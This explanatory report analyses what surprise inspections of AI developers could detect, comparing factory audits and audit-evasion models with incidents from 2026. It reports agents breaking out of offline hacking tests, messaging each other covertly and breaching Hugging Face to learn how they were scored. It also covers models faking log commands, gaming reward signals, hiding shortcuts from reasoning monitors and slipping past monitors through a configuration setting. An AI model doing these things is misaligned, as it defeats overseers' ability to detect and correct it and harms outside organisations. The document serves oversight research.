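# What Unannounced Inspections of AI Developers Could Realistically Detect

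## What an unannounced inspection is and what an AI developer has to inspect

An unannounced inspection is a visit whose date the inspected company does not know in advance. Regulators use such visits in food hygiene, drug manufacturing and nuclear safeguards, and some clothing brands send private auditors to their suppliers' factories unannounced. Nobody has yet reported one at an AI developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models, but outsiders have started to visit by appointment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two visits in 2026 by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. One METR evaluator spent three weeks at Anthropic in March. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI after OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The chief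 executives of both developers have since promised more of these embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to systems, staff and documents. What would inspectors who arrived at one of these companies without warning find that they would miss with a month's notice?

A car or a toy mostly endangers the people who buy it, so testing it before sale makes sense. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, argues that a powerful model can do harm earlier, while it is still inside the company. Thieves can steal it and employees can misuse it. An agent, a model that carries out tasks by taking actions on computers, could sabotage research or copy itself to outside machines.

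The practices relevant to an inspection happen mostly out of public view. A developer may use a new model in its own work (internal deployment) before anyone has tested it for dangerous abilities. It may run agents without monitoring them, skip tests that its published safety policy promises, keep quiet about an incident, or train a model without making the required declaration.

Some of these are hard to define. Skipping a promised test is a breach only if the promise is firm, and Charnock and colleagues quote policies that leave developers a lot of discretion. Anthropic's provides for evaluation by external parties "as appropriate", and OpenAI's for independent evaluation "when available and feasible". Undeclared training is a breach only if there is a duty to declare it, and commitments to limit the pace of development mostly don't exist yet.

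Gaps in monitoring are better documented. METR found that Anthropic's monitors missed all agent traffic outside Claude Code, the company's coding tool, and also missed the calls that agents make to subordinate agents. OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of its traffic was unmonitored, but the monitors that read its models' reasoning were not running on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Monitoring coverage, the share of agents' activity that some automated or human check examines, can evidently be very high on average and zero for the activity that matters most. METR's visit also found weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. A month's notice would not have helped Anthropic hide them, though preparing for the visit might have led its engineers to find them. Surprise matters most for things that a company knows about and can change temporarily for an inspection.

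### Degrees of notice

In an announced inspection, the company knows the date. In a semi-announced inspection, it knows only a window within which the visit will fall, and in an unannounced one it has no notice of the date. The terms come from factory auditing. *Minimum Requirements* (2026), published by Sedex, a membership organisation through which buyers and suppliers share audit results, sets the semi-announced window at three weeks or more. The site may exclude a few days, limited to one a week if the window is shorter than a month. In Sedex's worked example, a factory with a window from 3 to 23 June asks to exclude the first four days because its managers are away. The request fails because a three-week window allows only three excluded days.

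A site knows the rough date of a semi-announced visit, and at least two weeks beforehand the auditors normally also send it an agenda, a list of the documents they will want and a list of the people who should be available. Only unannounced visits omit this. The two are easy to confuse because the "unannounced" assessments that Charnock and colleagues discuss for AI developers are random spot checks within an agreed period, which a factory auditor would call semi-announced.

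Even that much uncertainty meets resistance. In early 2025 Sedex proposed to abolish announced audits. According to Sedex's *Updates to SMETA guidance following external consultation* (2025), webinar participants split almost evenly on whether the change would bring the promised benefits, and 48% of those who replied by email thought it unworkable. A common complaint was that personnel staff and their paperwork were at another location. Sedex kept announced audits, made semi-announced ones the default and now asks anyone who books an announced audit to record a reason. An AI developer could complain with more justification that the relevant staff and records are elsewhere.

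### Detection, deterrence and correction

An inspection detects a practice when the inspectors find and report it. The detection probability is the chance that they do so if the practice exists. Deterrence happens earlier, when the company avoids the practice because inspectors could visit on any day. If deterrence succeeds, the inspectors find nothing, and their report looks the same as one from inspectors who missed everything. Correction happens after detection, if somebody makes the company change.

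Organizations use unannounced inspections for different purposes. Social Accountability Accreditation Services (SAAS), which oversees the firms that certify factories against the SA8000 labour standard, says its surprise visits are meant to keep factories from altering their normal activities, so that auditors get a more realistic view, and not necessarily to "catch" anyone. The Responsible Business Alliance (RBA), an electronics industry body, sees the main value of a site visit as correcting problems rather than identifying them. Under its rules, a serious finding of forced or child labour makes a site subject to an unannounced RBA audit over the following twelve months, presumably to check whether the correction has lasted.

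Inspections often find problems that then go uncorrected. An auditor interviewed for Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022) met someone from the brand a year after her audit and realised that the brand had not read the report. Transparentem, a group that investigates labour abuses, found risks of forced labour at eight Malaysian garment factories and contacted 46 brands that bought from them. Thirty-four agreed to work on a remedy, and eight contributed money towards repaying the workers' recruitment fees. Even if a surprise visit to an AI developer detected a problem, a board, a regulator or a court would still have to correct it.

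### What there is to inspect

The table below lists the main things an inspector could examine. It draws largely on the inventory that Charnock and colleagues compiled for embedded assessments.

| What | Description | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Offices | The rooms and company laptops where staff work | Who takes decisions, and how ordinary work differs from written procedure |
| Data centres | Buildings full of AI chips, which the developer owns or rents | How much computing is going on, and for whom |
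| Training runs | The computation that produces or changes a model | Undeclared training; rewards that encourage bad behaviour |
| Checkpoints | Saved copies of a model at points in its training | Behaviour that appeared during training and is no longer visible in the finished model |
| Agents at work | Models acting on the company's own computers | What they can reach, and whether a monitor covers them |
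| Monitors and sandboxes | Programs that watch agents, and closed environments that confine them | Whether the safeguards work when somebody tests them |
| Logs and reports | Agent transcripts, test results, incident files, records of permissions and chip use | What happened over past months |
| Internal messages | Chat channels, email, minutes | What staff knew, and when |
| Staff | Researchers, engineers, security teams, managers | Practices that nobody wrote down |

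An inspector can see very little of this by walking through the building. A factory auditor can spot a blocked fire exit, but an inspector in a developer's office would see people at screens and couldn't tell whether an untested model was writing code for them. The work and the records of it are on computer systems, so she needs an account on the right ones, with the right permissions, before she can inspect much.

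The data is often held elsewhere, too. Developers rent much of their compute, the processing work that chips perform, from cloud companies. Anthropic, for instance, has long used chips belonging to Amazon and Google. A developer that uses Slack for internal conversations has them on another firm's servers. Inspectors who arrive unannounced at the developer's office may therefore not be able to reach the evidence that day. Outside storage also helps inspectors, because the developer cannot edit another company's copy of a record. A cloud company's invoice for chip-hours, for example, is a durable record, meaning evidence of a practice that remains after the practice stops.

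There is also a lot of material to inspect. For the OpenAI investigation, METR and Redwood Research worked through roughly 1,300 agent transcripts and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used. They had to give much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They planned two days on site but spent six, and the AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000 in model usage fees.

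Inspectors cannot get round all this by testing the model. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may then behave differently. Charnock and colleagues cite the case of OpenAI's o3 model, whose rate of voicing this awareness rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training.

Staff can shorten the search, but each of them knows only a part. An infrastructure engineer knows which jobs are running on the chips, an alignment researcher knows which tests the model has had, and both may be unaware of what the company has promised the public. At Anthropic, METR found that changing a single setting made an agent's traffic look as if it came from outside Claude Code, so the monitors ignored it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's systems, so an inspector who had arrived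 that morning would probably not have found it without help from staff.

### The social audit

The closest well-studied parallel to such a visit is the social audit, in which an auditor, usually a private firm, checks a factory's working conditions against a buyer's code of conduct. Brands adopted these audits as they moved production to suppliers abroad. A group of British retailers founded Sedex in 2001, and its audit method, SMETA, followed in 2004. Sedex's *Introduction to SMETA* (2025) describes the method as the most widely used in the world. SMETA covers labour standards and health and safety, with fuller coverage of environment and business ethics as an option. Each audit produces a report listing things to correct, with no pass or fail grade.

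The buyer, the supplier or the factory itself can order and pay for the audit. Human Rights Watch cites a 2021 analysis of a large supplier to 70 brands, in which nearly half the brands made the factory pay $645 to $3,700 per audit.

The length of an audit depends on the number of workers. Sedex measures it in auditor-days of eight hours, and a factory with 300 workers gets two. Sedex's *Glossary* (2025) explains that two auditor-days can mean one auditor for two days or two auditors for one day. In that time the auditors hold an opening meeting with management, tour the site by a route they choose, interview managers, talk to 26 workers (six alone, the rest in groups of five), check those workers' files and hold closing meetings. They check at least three months of pay and hours for each of these workers, which makes at least 78 monthly records. The worker interviews take about six hours,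 leaving ten for everything else, including writing the list of corrections.

Auditors acknowledge that this is limited. One told Human Rights Watch about an investigation of an Asian manufacturer that took 100 staff days and uncovered several thousand undocumented or irregular workers. He said brands rarely pay for that kind of work, and do so when a scandal reaches the front pages or the United States threatens an import ban. A cheaper safeguard is the back-check, a second, independent inspection of the same site to test the first inspector's report.

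### Why factories, and where the comparison strains

Factory audits are a useful comparison because factories have strong reasons to pass. A supplier with a bad report may lose its orders, and some managers have told workers they would lose their jobs if they answered truthfully. Auditors therefore encounter coaching, in which managers tell workers beforehand what to say; double bookkeeping, in which factories keep one set of records for inspectors and another that shows what happened; and staged compliance, in which managers fix conditions for the visit and let them lapse afterwards. The standard defence is to cross-check records made for different purposes against each other, or records against testimony, to find contradictions. An AI developer that could face a lawsuit or a delayed release over a bad finding has similar incentives, whether or not it would act on them.

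Auditors also have an incentive to go easy on the companies that pay them. Human Rights Watch cites a 2016 study of 16,795 audits at 5,819 factories, in which auditors found fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer did. AI developers may end up paying their own auditors too. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance, which lets them choose the auditor.

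*Governing Global Supply Chain Sustainability through the Ethical Audit Regime* (LeBaron, Lister and Dauvergne, 2017) describes two decades of evidence that supply chain audits generally fail to detect or correct problems. Its own evidence comes from a survey of 31 suppliers at a Chinese trade fair, 38 longer interviews with auditors and their corporate clients, and other fieldwork. Only two interviewees spoke well of audits as a way to raise standards. This testimony covers one industry and does not measure how much audits miss. It also mostly concerns announced or semi-announced visits, so it is weaker evidence against unannounced ones. Studies that directly compared announced and unannounced visits are a better guide.

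AI developers differ from factories in ways that limit the comparison. A garment supplier's customers can demand an audit and leave if they dislike the result. No single customer has that leverage over OpenAI or Anthropic, and METR got access because the companies agreed. Even in factories, private auditors have little power, and LeBaron and colleagues point out that they cannot make an owner open a locked drawer. A factory auditor at least works from a fixed code and local labour law, while an inspector at an AI developer would have to work largely from the developer's own policies, including qualifiers such as "as appropriate". The 2016 study could find a pattern across thousands of factories even if many individual audits were poor, but nothing similar is possible with a handful of developers and two embedded assessments.

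An AI developer may also need less time than a factory to hide problems. A factory manager needs hours or days to clear the exits, send underage workers away and write a second set of timesheets. An engineer may be able to switch on a monitor or cut an agent's permissions in minutes, so a long wait at reception could give the developer time to make these changes before inspectors get in. Last month's activity is harder to hide, because its traces are spread over many systems, some of which belong to other companies.

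## Deciding which unsafe practices surprise can help to catch

An inspection exposes an unsafe practice only if four conditions are met. The practice, or some trace of it, must still be there when the inspectors start work (presence). They must examine the right place (search), realise what they are looking at (recognition) and put it in their report (reporting). The probability of detection is the product of the probabilities of meeting each condition, given that the earlier ones were met.

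Surprise mainly affects whether an unsafe practice is still present when inspectors arrive. Whether they find, recognize and report it depends on who they are and what they can access. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill's study of nearly 17,000 factory audits, found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit, when they were less experienced or less trained, and when the team had been to that supplier before. An unannounced visit does not correct for poor training, which presumably makes auditors worse at finding and recognizing violations, or for payment by the supplier, which presumably makes them less willing to report them.

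Suppose a company can hide a practice within a day. In this invented example, presence is 0.2 if the company has a month's notice and 0.8 if the visit is a surprise. Search is 0.5, recognition 0.6 and reporting 0.9 in both cases.

- With notice: 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 5%
- With surprise: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 22%

Surprise makes inspectors four times as likely to detect the practice, but they still miss it nearly four times out of five. Even if the practice were certain to be present during the inspection, they would catch it only 27% of the time.

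Now take a practice that leaves a durable record. Presence is 0.9 whether or not the company has notice, so the detection probability is 24% either way and surprise adds nothing. (It isn't 1 because records have holes. Charnock and colleagues mention an estimate that about 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts in the OpenAI investigation, because of technical resets and runs that ended early.)

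Surprise can also make an inspection less effective. If the right engineer is away and nobody has set up the inspectors' accounts, search might fall from 0.5 to 0.3. The practice that a company can hide in a day then has a 13% chance of detection, which is still better than the 5% with notice. But for the practice with a durable record, the chance drops from 24% to 15%, so an announced inspection would have been better.

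### Hiding time and warning time

Whether surprise improves presence depends on how long hiding takes. The hiding time is what the company needs to stop a practice and remove its traces, or make them look harmless. The warning time runs from the moment the company learns of the visit to the moment the inspectors can see the relevant system, so it includes any wait in the lobby and any wait for a login. Surprise helps when

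warning time of a surprise visit < hiding time < notice before an announced visit.

Suppose an announced visit comes with a month's notice, and inspectors who arrive unannounced need two days to get working accounts. Surprise then helps only with practices that take between two days and a month to hide. If a practice takes an hour to hide, the company can hide it before inspectors get access on either kind of visit, and if it takes six months, the company doesn't have enough time in either case. If the inspectors already had accounts and could log in ten minutes after arriving, surprise would also help them catch the practice that takes an hour to hide.

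Charnock and colleagues expect that AI developers may need time to vet evaluators, give them managed laptops and arrange supervision. If all of this happens after the inspectors arrive, the developer has several days' warning before the inspection begins.

If a company knows the window in which inspectors will visit, it can correct an unsafe practice on the first day and keep it corrected until the visit is over. Whether it would do so depends partly on how burdensome the correction is to maintain. Running the most capable monitors on all agent traffic is very expensive, so developers often use cheaper ones for most of it, but a company could perhaps afford the expense for three weeks. Keeping a new model away from its own researchers for three months would be a much greater burden.

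### Three classes of practice

Unsafe practices fall into three classes: those a company conceals and can quickly reverse, those it conceals but that leave lasting records, and those it doesn't know about.

Transparentem's *Hidden Harm* (2021) reports evidence of audit deception at most of the worksites in the investigations it had disclosed since 2019. People from nearly 20 garment factories and spinning mills in India, Malaysia and Myanmar described how employers and recruiters hid workers who appeared to be employed unlawfully, coached others to lie and falsified documents. False documents take the most work because they have to agree with every other document the auditor might see.

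The practices that an AI developer can reverse quickly are mostly settings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes "configuration drift", in which the same model becomes riskier because somebody has enabled a new tool, relaxed a filter or changed how the system routes some users' requests. The paper uses drift to explain why audit results go out of date, but a developer could also use small changes like these to make a system look safer during an audit.

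Undeclared training leaves durable records because it uses chips that somebody has to pay for, but those records are hard to read. Brundage and colleagues propose compute accounting, which means checking that a company did what it said by tracking how it used its computing power. They call this technically challenging and expect less intensive audits to rely on the company's word. Inspectors looking for undeclared training are therefore most likely to fail at finding the relevant records or recognizing what they show, and a specialist in chip-usage data would help them more than arriving unexpectedly.

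A surprise visit has no advantage in finding unsafe practices that staff don't know about, because nobody is hiding them. For example, Anthropic has reported that a technical error made rewards depend partly on the model's scratchpad, the text in which it reasons, during 8% of training episodes. Such rewards can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, which makes the reasoning less useful to monitors. Surprise would not help to find this kind of error, just as it would not help with the monitoring gaps that METR found at Anthropic. If staff discover a flaw and decide to keep quiet about it, though, they have something to hide, and surprise can then help to catch it.

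The table applies this to ten practices. The hiding times are guesses, since nobody has measured them. They assume that the staff involved cooperate in hiding the practice. Many of the traces come from the lists of evidence in Charnock and colleagues' paper.

| Practice | Class | Hiding time | Likely trace | Value of surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents working without a monitor | Reversible | Minutes to hours | Old transcripts with no monitor score; history of monitor settings | High, if inspectors get access fast |
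| Agents with more permissions than their tasks need | Reversible | Minutes to hours | Records of permission changes | High, if inspectors get access fast |
| Agents running outside a sandbox that company policy requires | Reversible | Hours to days | Activity logs, network traffic | High |
| Monitor alerts that nobody has read | Reversible | Days | Dates on which staff opened and closed each alert | Medium: a rush of closures before a visit is a clue |
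| Internal use of a model before its promised tests | Recorded | Hours to withdraw the model, weeks to remove signs of its use | Usage logs, staff messages | Medium: inspectors may see it in use |
| A promised test that nobody ran | Recorded | Weeks | Missing raw results, or results dated after the decision | Low |
| An incident that the company kept quiet | Recorded | Weeks | Messages, incident files, records of any outside victim | Low |
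| An undeclared training run | Recorded | Weeks to months | Invoices for chip-hours, job records, checkpoints | Low |
| A test environment connected to the internet by mistake | Unknown | None needed | Network logs | None |
| Rewards that depend by mistake on the model's reasoning | Unknown | None needed | Training configuration | None |

Even the reversible practices usually leave some record in a log. If inspectors can read complete logs that they trust for the past six months, they have less need to catch anyone in the act. Surprise is therefore most useful when a developer can hide a practice quickly and keeps poor records.

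Brundage and colleagues reserve unannounced inspections for the highest of their four audit levels, along with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and whistleblower bounties. They thought this level might be ready in late 2027 at the earliest. Their second level takes months, might cost a million dollars or more, and can expose negligence and cherry-picked test results, but it assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditors. Detecting hidden training runs probably requires the top level's more demanding measures. An unannounced check of the monitor settings doesn't require them, so there seems to be no good reason to leave it out of a second-level audit.

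### How more auditing can produce more hiding

So far we have assumed that the company's effort to hide unsafe practices is fixed, but in practice it would respond to the inspections. Plambeck and Taylor (2015) modeled this mathematically for factories in *Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit*, and found that a buyer who audits more can end up with a more dangerous supplier.

In the model, the buyer decides how hard to audit. The supplier decides how much to spend on care, which makes the factory more likely to be safe, and how much to spend on hiding, which makes an auditor more likely to miss a problem. A supplier that fails the audit loses the order. Let *a* be the chance that the audit exposes an unsafe factory that hides nothing, *s* the chance that the factory is safe and *h* the chance that hiding works. The supplier then fails with probability

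*a*(1 − *s*)(1 − *h*).

Care and hiding are substitutes, because a safe factory has little to hide and a factory that hides well has less reason to be safe. Stricter auditing makes both more worthwhile, but it can increase hiding so much that the factory takes less care. This happens when C′(*h*) > (1 − *h*)C″(*h*), which Plambeck and Taylor call the backfiring condition. Here *h* is the probability that hiding works, and C(*h*) is the cost of hiding. When the cost rises with the square of *h*, the condition simplifies to *h* > ½, so more auditing reduces care once hiding works more than half the time. The published version of *Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit* gives a similar rule of thumb, that auditing backfires if the supplier is likely to hide information successfully.

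A simplified version with invented numbers shows the effect. The order is worth 10 to the supplier, care costs 10*s*² and hiding costs 4*h*². The supplier chooses *s* and *h* to maximize 10[1 − *a*(1 − *s*)(1 − *h*)] − 10*s*² − 4*h*².

| Strictness of the audit (*a*) | Hiding works (*h*) | Factory is safe (*s*) | Audit catches the factory if it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | 10% | 20% |
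| 50% | 56% | 11% | 22% |
| 70% | 82% | 6% | 13% |

Making the audit stricter helps a little from 30% to 50%, but going from 50% to 70% makes things worse. The supplier hides so much better that the audit catches fewer unsafe factories, and with less risk of getting caught, the supplier also takes less care.

Surprise differs from stricter auditing because it mainly raises the cost of hiding. If that cost doubles to 8*h*² while *a* stays at 70%, hiding works only 34% of the time, the factory is safe 23% of the time, and the audit catches an unsafe factory 46% of the time. On these numbers, taking away the supplier's preparation time would be much better than sending more auditors.

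But Plambeck and Taylor warn that making deception harder can backfire. In their model, the supplier keeps hiding until one more step costs more than it is worth, so the cost of that step matters more than the total. Surprise visits might push a factory from last-minute staging to permanent double bookkeeping, which is expensive to set up but makes each further false entry cheap. In a Newswise news release about an earlier version of the paper, Taylor mentions hidden wastewater pipes and software that produces two sets of reports. A factory with either has a hiding time of effectively zero, so surprise won't catch it.

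When the backfiring condition holds, a buyer can get a supplier to take more care by paying it less, because the supplier then has less to lose from a failed audit and less reason to hide. In the example with *a* at 70% and the original cost of hiding, cutting the value of the order from 10 to 7 raises the chance of a safe factory from 6% to 11%. This suggests that drastic consequences for AI developers after a bad finding could be counterproductive if hiding usually works.

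A later model, in *Audit and Remediation Strategies in the Presence of Evasion Capabilities* (Wang, de Véricourt and Sun, 2024), deals more directly with timing. A problem arises at a random moment, and only the company can see it and spend effort on making audits less effective. Random audits are best unless evasion doesn't work very well and the company cannot afford to correct the problem itself, in which case a fixed schedule is better. This result roughly fits the distinction between reversible practices and durable records, although this model too assumes that the company knows about the problem.

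The evidence that the backfiring condition is common in factories is only anecdotal, as Plambeck and Taylor acknowledge. *Distortion by Audit*, by Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, gives better evidence of a related effect in Chile, where audits led public bodies to buy less through auctions. Auditors ran more than twice as many checks on an auction as on a comparable direct contract, and found twice as many infractions. Cato Institute's *Can Audits Backfire* considers another explanation, that officials felt safe from a second audit the following year, but procurement officers and auditors said in interviews that they didn't believe this. Officials apparently moved towards direct contracts because auditors had less to check in them.

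Staff at an AI developer could react the same way, by writing fewer test plans and keeping less detailed logs. Inspectors would then have fewer of the durable records that make surprise unnecessary for many practices. They would have to treat missing records as a finding, much as Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason.

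### Where the model could fail for AI developers

Plambeck and Taylor's supplier hides because it would lose the order if it failed an audit. An AI developer has little reason to spend much on hiding if a bad report would bring only a few days of awkward headlines, rather than a lawsuit or a delayed release. More inspection should then lead the developer to take more care, just as care increases between the first two rows of the example.

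Hiding unsafe practices may also be harder at an AI developer than at a factory. Engineers need accurate logs for their own work, so falsifying them would spoil experiments as well as mislead inspectors. Many employees would know, and some will leave for competitors. Hotlines like those Taylor suggests for factory workers would add to the risk of exposure. But inspectors understand AI systems far less well than the engineers do, a gap that factory auditors rarely face. The prediction depends on whether a developer that tried to hide something would succeed more than half the time, which nobody knows.

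The model's results about penalties carry over less well. In one of Plambeck and Taylor's numerical examples, the supplier has to pay the buyer when harm occurs. Because this compensation reduces the buyer's losses, the buyer audits less (*a* falls from 62% to 38%), and the chance of a safe factory falls from 36% to 28%. A regulator legally required to carry out a fixed amount of inspection couldn't cut back in this way. In the model, if auditing stays constant, a penalty for harm makes the supplier take more care and hide less.

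## How known safety failures at AI developers came to light

In most of the safety failures that AI developers have made public, nobody seems to have been hiding anything at the time, because the company didn't know about the problem. At OpenAI, however, some employees saw part of a problem weeks before the people in charge understood it, and Reuters has reported that the company later kept quiet about a related incident.

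### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, in an environment that should have been cut off from the internet. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found a way to message each other, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They did this mainly to learn how the test was scored.

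The timeline in OpenAI's technical report on the incident includes several moments at which somebody noticed something:

- 12 May: an agent leaves the first message for other agents in an internal store of software packages.
- Around 26 May: a team at OpenAI sees an agent using this message board, and cases of forbidden internet access.
- 27 June: a security tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to the hacking test, and on-call staff advise that there is no need to stop the run.
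- 5 July: the package store has crashed, and responders find that an unauthorized user has administrator-level control of it. They take it offline and rebuild it.
- 7 July: the hacking tests resume.
- 11 to 13 July: agents break into Hugging Face.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announces a security incident.
- 19 July: another alert goes off at OpenAI.
- 20 July: OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere. It contacts Hugging Face, and the companies work out that they are probably investigating the same incident.
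- 21 July: OpenAI tells the public.

OpenAI therefore connected the break-in to its own agents nine days after the break-in started and about ten weeks after the first message. According to OpenAI's first public statement, as summarized in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, its security team discovered the odd activity, Hugging Face detected and stopped it on its own systems, and the two teams then made contact. The later timeline shows that Hugging Face cut the agents off six days before the OpenAI alert that led to them. Hugging Face said in Scientific American that its own AI had been integral to the detection.

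A one-day unannounced inspection at a random point in the year would have had less than a 1% chance of coinciding with the break-in, which lasted three days. The message board existed for most of ten weeks, but inspectors would have had to look for it in a package store, in a section that eventually held about 20 million entries.

Inspectors would have been more likely to find evidence of the problem in OpenAI's records. The company had an alert on file from 27 June and a security incident involving an unexplained administrator account from 5 July. An inspector who asked for the past month's incidents should have received both, whether or not the visit was announced. She might not have understood them any better than OpenAI's responders, who, unlike her, knew the systems. OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages.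 An outsider might have been less willing to restart the tests two days later, but that is speculation.

Inspectors could much more easily have learned, just by asking, that no monitor was reading the agents' reasoning during the hacking tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate was made with hindsight, and a page only helps if the recipient stops the run, which did not happen in June.

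### What three investigators learned in six days

OpenAI then invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate. The three people who went, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026), already knew roughly what had happened, when, and which models had done it. Inspectors on a surprise visit would normally know none of this.

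Even so, the planned two days were not enough. On their first two trips, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they received 1,196 from a broader search, some of which they already had, bringing the total to about 1,300. If they had stopped after two days, they would have seen about a fifth of these transcripts. They would also have misunderstood who did what, because until the third trip they thought the name of an agent that organized much of the cheating referred to a phase of the agents' project. The investigation took three people six days, or 18 person-days, compared with two person-days for an audit of a factory with 300 workers.

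AI agents did most of the reading, at a cost of roughly $400,000. They were fast but careless. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Most of them ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying on behalf of the agents it was reading about, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

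To check how complete the record was, the investigators took 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They estimated from this sample that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. At least 96 transcripts also contained commands that the agents had faked, although the fakes the investigators found were all small and obvious tests. Agents can therefore damage logs without anybody at the company wanting them to, which matters because inspectors rely on logs when a company has had time to tidy up everything else.

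OpenAI set most of the limits on the investigation. It chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators could request data but not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves, and they couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had also made inaccessible to its own researchers. The seven questions they had agreed to answer did not include whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether the agents' behavior was part of a broader pattern.

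Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions and say that the text notes anything important to those conclusions that OpenAI removed. METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models. But the researchers acknowledge that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

### Anthropic searches its own transcripts

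OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 test runs for similar cases, starting on 23 July (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, the earliest in April. The test environment was meant to be offline, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that ran it, left it connected to the internet. Neither company noticed for about three months. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organizations before publishing, and neither had noticed the unauthorized access.

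The incidents occurred in six of the 141,006 runs. An inspector reading 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding one. Anthropic needed only a day to find them because it knew what to search for. But an inspector could have found the underlying fault without reading any transcripts, by asking an engineer to load a web page from inside the environment. Anthropic includes a similar check among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

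In August, while assembling transcripts for a planned METR investigation, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case of similar severity.

The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months and came to light because Anthropic knew that outsiders were going to look. If METR had arrived unannounced, Anthropic would have had no reason to assemble those transcripts beforehand, and METR might have spent its time on the three incidents that were already known. Advance notice can work better than surprise for finding failures that a company isn't aware of, because the company does some of the searching itself. This is only one case, though, and the benefit depends on the company reporting what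 it finds.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. The models had mostly written in their reasoning that they believed the internet was part of a simulation. After a longer analysis, Anthropic concluded that the models had tended to disregard evidence that the internet was real, and that its own claims based on their written reasoning had been too strong. An inspector interviewing staff at the end of July would presumably have heard the earlier explanation from everyone, in good faith.

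### Meta and a shared contractor

On 6 August the news site The Information published a similar story about Meta. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cited people familiar with the matter and reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had reached the internet during a test, broken into another company and changed that company's systems. Meta confirmed the incident the same day. It attributed the incident to a configuration error by Irregular (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026) and promised a full retrospective once it had all the facts (Osmonbekov, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, 2026).

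It is unclear who first noticed the incident, or whether Meta would have announced it without a journalist's call. Anthropic had described its own cases only a week earlier, so Meta may not have finished investigating. The News reported that Irregular told Reuters this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue".

If so, one visit to Irregular could have exposed the fault for both developers. Inspectors allowed to enter only the developers' own offices would have had to find it separately at each one, with less direct access to it. They would also have missed another incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute on 4 August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet during the institute's own tests.

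Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, told Osmonbekov that she was "taken aback" by how long the developers had taken to detect such behavior, and that they had not been monitoring their models in real time. Inspectors could have checked for real-time monitoring at any point in the first half of 2026. With a month's notice, a developer might have installed it before they came. The inspectors would then have missed its earlier absence, but the monitoring might have prevented the incident if the developer had left it on after the inspection.

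### Mistakes in training

Some failures occur during training and do not directly harm anyone outside the company. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one that staff caught as early as any inspector realistically could have. In February, they noticed that a model in training was addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that did not mention one. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a checkpoint that predated the behavior.

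Anthropic's accidental training on its models' written reasoning was harder to fix. The company traced it to several configuration mistakes and realized that messy code had caused other faults too. In April it froze changes to its training environments (the tasks and scoring rules it uses to train models) for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems ranging from broken tasks to rewards that a model could earn by cheating.

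In October 2026, Google disclosed a similar error in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An inspector who judged the model by its written reasoning could have mistaken this for an improvement.

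To find such an error, an inspector would need to know which part of the scoring code to open, then compare it with the company's policy. Wrongly dismissed warnings would be easier to detect. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. An inspector could have someone else judge a sample of dismissed warnings again. She could announce this check in advance, unless she suspected the reviewers of dismissing warnings on purpose.

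OpenAI had another containment failure after the Hugging Face incident. As it explained in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, a research model gained limited internet access, after which OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI seems to have discovered this failure itself. But it had started tightening its network controls in July, so inspectors who returned in September to test the repairs might have found a gap.

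### What OpenAI kept quiet about

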